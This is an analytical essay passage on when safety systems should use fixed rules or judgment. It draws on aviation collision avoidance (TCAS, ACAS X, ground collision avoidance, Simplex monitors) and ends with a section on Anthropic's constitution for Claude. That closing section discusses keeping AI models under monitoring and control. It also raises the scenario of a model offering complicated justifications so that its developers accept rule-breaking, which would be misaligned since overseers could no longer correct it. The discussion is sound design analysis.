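A rule that keeps planes away from the ground needs at least one exception, because planes have to land. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the system for light aircraft that suppresses automatic recoveries near runways. It protected the plane in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated flights. They then replayed the tracks of more than 8,000 real flights and found that the system would have taken over unnecessarily at least once in 34% of them, mostly near airports.

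Some of these false activations happened because the runway exception failed to apply. Others happened during touch-and-go practice, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again, or during training for emergency landings. The exception depends on the plane's position, which doesn't always indicate what the pilot is trying to do.

The replayed flights totaled about 3,000 hours, so there was nearly one needless activation per flight hour. LeClair and colleagues propose a limit of one per 1,000 hours in cruise, and one per 10 hours even for continuous low flying in mountains. They report few nuisance activations in 53 test flights of a related system, but those flights used different software and aircraft setup. Hook and colleagues also had to reconstruct some flight details, such as bank angle, from position data.

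Light aircraft are harder to protect without false alarms because their autopilots generally pull up at less than 2 g. A gentler recovery has to start earlier, when more of the pilots heading toward the ground still have a plan to avoid it. LeClair and colleagues found that giving the system several escape routes, such as turning left or right, lets it intervene late with less force.

Each exception also removes some protection. If a system switches itself off whenever the landing gear is down, it can't save a pilot who lowers the gear and then flies toward a hillside. A designer should therefore count the emergencies an exception would cause the system to miss as well as the false alarms it would prevent.

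Exceptions can also accumulate until nobody understands the rule. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners, grew this way over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) reports that TCAS contains rules "whose justification has been lost." Exceptions can also conflict when two apply at once, so each pair has to be checked. Ten exceptions make 45 pairs, and 30 make 435. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest version of TCAS at the time had taken nearly six years to develop and validate, though it contained only a few changes.

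This arrangement therefore suits a short list. It handles a "broken leg" well if somebody has foreseen it, and designers can keep the list manageable by storing the reason and a test case with each entry.

### Running both at once

A machine can also run a rule and judgment side by side. AgileThinker, the game-playing agent, ran a quick model alongside a slow planner, and only the quick model could choose the move. If both can choose, their choices can conflict, and a machine a few seconds from a collision may not have time to resolve the conflict.

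Airliners have long had two sources of instructions. Air traffic controllers keep planes apart, and TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend if that fails. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes what happened when two planes approached each other over Überlingen, Germany, on July 1, 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because the controller had told them to. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the planes collided.

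Either source of instructions might have worked alone. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart. If neither plane had carried TCAS and the second had stayed level, the first would presumably have passed below it. The combination was fatal, and neither crew could reliably find out in time which source the other was following.

Suppose two crews choose independently between the machine and the controller, and each follows the machine 80% of the time. They will follow different sources in 32% of conflicts (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). That figure falls to zero if everyone always follows the machine, or if everyone always follows the controller. A consistent order of precedence can therefore be safer than letting each crew pick the adviser it thinks is better, provided everyone knows the order before the emergency.

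A system that gives clear orders still needs a plan for when people don't follow them. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that one plane wasn't complying and instructed the other to climb. Its logic did not allow that reversal at the time, but engineers later changed it to handle this situation.

Predictable rules help agents coordinate because the best action for each agent depends on what the others do. Suppose two planes are safe only if one climbs and the other descends. Each works out independently which of them should climb, and each is right 90% of the time. Their choices are compatible if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). In the other 18% of cases, they both climb or both descend.

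TCAS keeps two planes from both climbing or both descending by sending messages between them. When one plane selects a climb, it sends the other a message not to climb. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the plane with the higher identification number has to reverse. The number has nothing to do with which plane is better placed to reverse, but comparing the numbers always gives both planes the same answer.

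The rule that agents share doesn't have to be short. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, selects its maneuvers from a huge table but can use the same messages as TCAS. The case for rules that others can predict from outside is stronger for machines that can't exchange messages or that deal with people on the street. Some people will take advantage of that predictability, like the pedestrians who step out because they know a robotaxi will stop.

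### Deliberation stored beforehand

ACAS X shows how designers can work out decisions in advance. The older system, TCAS, assumes both planes will continue in a straight line and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough. Many hand-written rules adjust this procedure for sensor errors and for pilots who don't respond as assumed.

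For ACAS X, designers instead wrote a model of how planes and pilots are likely to move, and a list of penalties. A near collision has a very high penalty, an alert has a low one, and reversing an alert adds a further penalty. A computer then works backward from the moment of a possible collision.

In a small invented version, two planes are at the same altitude. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each second of alert carries a penalty of 1. Each second without an alert, the plane has a 60% chance of staying at the same relative altitude, a 20% chance of drifting up one level, and a 20% chance of drifting down one level. With an alert to climb, it has an 80% chance of moving up one level and otherwise stays where it is. An alert to descend works the same way in the other direction.

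With one second left, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 600 (60% of 1,000). An alert has an expected penalty of 201 (1 plus 20% of 1,000). The computer stores the lower figure, 201, as the penalty for being at the same altitude with one second left. It does the same for every other altitude, then uses those penalties to work out the best action with two seconds left, and so on.

| Seconds left | Expected cost of no alert now | Expected cost of an alert now |
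|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 201 |
| 2 | 121 | 42 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

With six seconds left, it is better to wait, because the planes may drift apart by themselves and there is still time to alert the pilot if they don't. With five seconds or less, it is better to alert. The time to start alerting follows from the penalties and probabilities, without anyone having to write a rule for it, and would change if they changed.

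For the real problem, the table can have to cover 10 million situations, but Kochenderfer and colleagues report that computing it took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The table filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X checks it once a second, allowing for uncertainty about the planes' positions and speeds.

Holland and colleagues compared the two systems in millions of simulated encounters. The table gives the risk of a near collision as a percentage of the risk with no system.

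| Risk of a near collision | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the system's own advice | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Not prevented by the system | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Total, as reported | 3.60% | 1.48% |

The total risk fell by 59%. In a replay of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, nearly all during normal flight, ACAS X issued 50% or 59% fewer alerts than TCAS had (the paper gives both figures). It also issued 28% fewer of the disruptive alerts that tell a pilot to start climbing or descending. In this case, designers improved safety without having to accept more false alarms.

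Both figures come from simulations by the team that developed ACAS X. The simulations compared it with a complicated set of hand-written rules, so they don't show how much better a precomputed table would do than a crude rule such as "brake."

The table, too, is designed for certain conditions. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS to planes landing side by side on parallel runways, because the designers had not included such landings in the model. They later built a separate table for these landings. Leaving a situation out of the model causes the same kind of trouble as leaving it out of a short rule, and the omission may be harder to notice among 10 million entries.

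A mistake in the costs can be just as serious. The first version of ACAS X that Holland and colleagues tested reversed its advice almost five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds, too often for any pilot to follow, and still failed to resolve the conflict. The designers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite. After nine rounds of changes, ACAS X reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

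### When to switch from the rule to judgment

A machine that has both a rule and judgment needs a way to choose between them in each case. Suppose the rule is wrong in 5% of cases inside its intended conditions and 40% outside them, while judgment is wrong in 12% of both. Let q be the chance that the present case is outside. The rule's chance of error is then

0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.05 + 0.35q

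The rule is better as long as this is below 0.12, which means that q must be below 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%.

Switching to judgment inside the intended conditions adds 7 percentage points of error, and failing to switch outside them adds 28. The threshold is therefore 7 / (7 + 28), or 0.2. This formula has the same form as the earlier one for choosing between false alarms and misses.

The threshold also depends on the deadline and the stakes. If missed deadlines raise judgment's error rate from 12% to 15%, the threshold rises to about 29%. If the error rate stays at 12% but errors outside the intended conditions do three times as much harm as errors inside them, the threshold falls to about 8%.

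The machine has to estimate q before time runs out, so the designer should do most of the work beforehand. The designer can measure how often unusual cases occur in each place and type of weather, and store the results as starting values. During the emergency, the machine only has to check for a few warning signs, such as a reading outside the range that engineers tested or two sensors that disagree.

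Suppose 2% of cases fall outside the intended conditions, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those cases and 5% of the others. In 10,000 cases, the sign will appear in 180 that are outside the conditions and 490 that are within them. After a warning, the probability q that a case is outside is therefore 180 / 670, or 27%, and the machine should switch away from the rule. If only 1% of cases were outside, q after a warning would be 15%, and the machine should stay with the rule.

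| Method | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always use judgment | 1,200 |
| Always use the rule | 570 |
| Switch after a warning, 5% false warnings | 554 |
| Switch after a warning, 10% false warnings | 588 |
| Switch with perfect knowledge | 514 |

The correct switches prevent about 50 errors, but the false ones add about 34. If the sign appears in 10% of ordinary cases instead of 5%, the false switches add more errors than the correct ones prevent, and the machine would do better with the plain rule alone. A designer should therefore compare any switching system with the plain rule before adding it.

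These figures don't include the effect of false switches on the people involved. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the alarms from earlier warning systems. If a system can prevent 98% of crashes but 10% of pilots turn it off, it will prevent only about 88%. If triggering earlier raised the 98% to 99% but led even 2% of pilots to turn the system off, it would prevent fewer crashes overall.

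Switching back and forth is another danger. If q hovers around 20%, a machine could begin to brake, start to steer around the obstacle and then brake again. The ACAS X designers' limit on reversals would help here too, by allowing the machine to switch only once in an emergency.

A Simplex monitor checks whether the fallback will still work after the next command, so it doesn't need to estimate q or judge whether the situation is unusual. This check is usually easier to compute, but it requires a fallback that is safe in nearly every situation. A plane near the ground can climb, for example, but a car on a highway may not have such a fallback.

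### Anthropic's case for firm rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document describing the values and behavior it wants its Claude language models to have, which it also uses to train them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They say that clear rules make the most sense in three situations:

- Errors are so costly that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what the model does.
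- The model's own judgment may not be robust enough.
- Without firm commitments, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for generally preferring judgment to rules in guiding Claude. First, Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic wants to trust it as people trust experienced professionals. Second, Anthropic believes that training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its wider character. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, may come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

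The constitution deals mostly with conversations and longer tasks, and it does not give speed as a reason for using rules. It still makes claims about rules and judgment that can be tested against the evidence from triage and aviation.

Aviation supports the point about predictability. TCAS prevents many collisions because each plane can rely on what the other will do, which was not the case at Überlingen. But a policy doesn't have to be simple to be predictable and possible to evaluate. Engineers could test and revise the huge ACAS X table nine times in 15 months, while a few changes to the hand-written rules of TCAS took years. Even a policy that people can evaluate may go unevaluated for a long time, as START did.

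The evidence that judgment is robust is mixed. An unconscious pilot cannot exercise judgment at all, which is the extreme case for a rule, and the judgment of English ambulance crews varied widely between services. Yet crews in the West Midlands seem to have done better than their checklist. Severe consequences alone therefore don't make a rule the better choice, so designers have to measure how good the judgment is.

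Rules protect a machine against persuasion, provided that software enforces them and they are not just text in a prompt. They protect it less well against people who have learned what triggers them and can use a firm rule to manipulate the machine, as activists did when they stopped robotaxis with traffic cones.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* adds another argument for rules. A model that relies on judgment can offer a complicated justification for almost anything it does, and some of its developers may accept it. If the model breaks a simple rule, the developers can more easily agree that something has gone wrong. This argument is also about coordination, in this case among the people monitoring the model.

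The comparison with experienced professionals has limits. Engineers locked even highly trained F-16 pilots out of some controls during a recovery, because a third of a second of bad input could be fatal. Professionals also earn trust in particular tasks, through practice and feedback, so a language model's skill at long tasks doesn't show that it will choose well in two seconds.

Triage and aviation can't test the argument about training, because flowcharts and lookup tables don't generalize from one rule to another. That argument is a reason for developers to be careful about which rules they train into a model, but it doesn't count against enforcing a rule in separate software, as a Simplex monitor does.

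The constitution includes a few *hard constraints*, which are things Claude should never do. This resembles judgment with simple rules as a last resort, but the same model must both exercise the judgment and follow the rules. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor is separate from the complex controller, so a fault in the controller's reasoning doesn't disable the check.

Outside the hard constraints, Claude's highest priority under the constitution is not undermining appropriate human oversight. This means Claude should respect an instruction to stop even when it is confident that its own judgment is right. The designers of Auto GCAS made a similar choice when they let pilots cancel a recovery, although a pilot who cancels one by mistake may die less than two seconds later.
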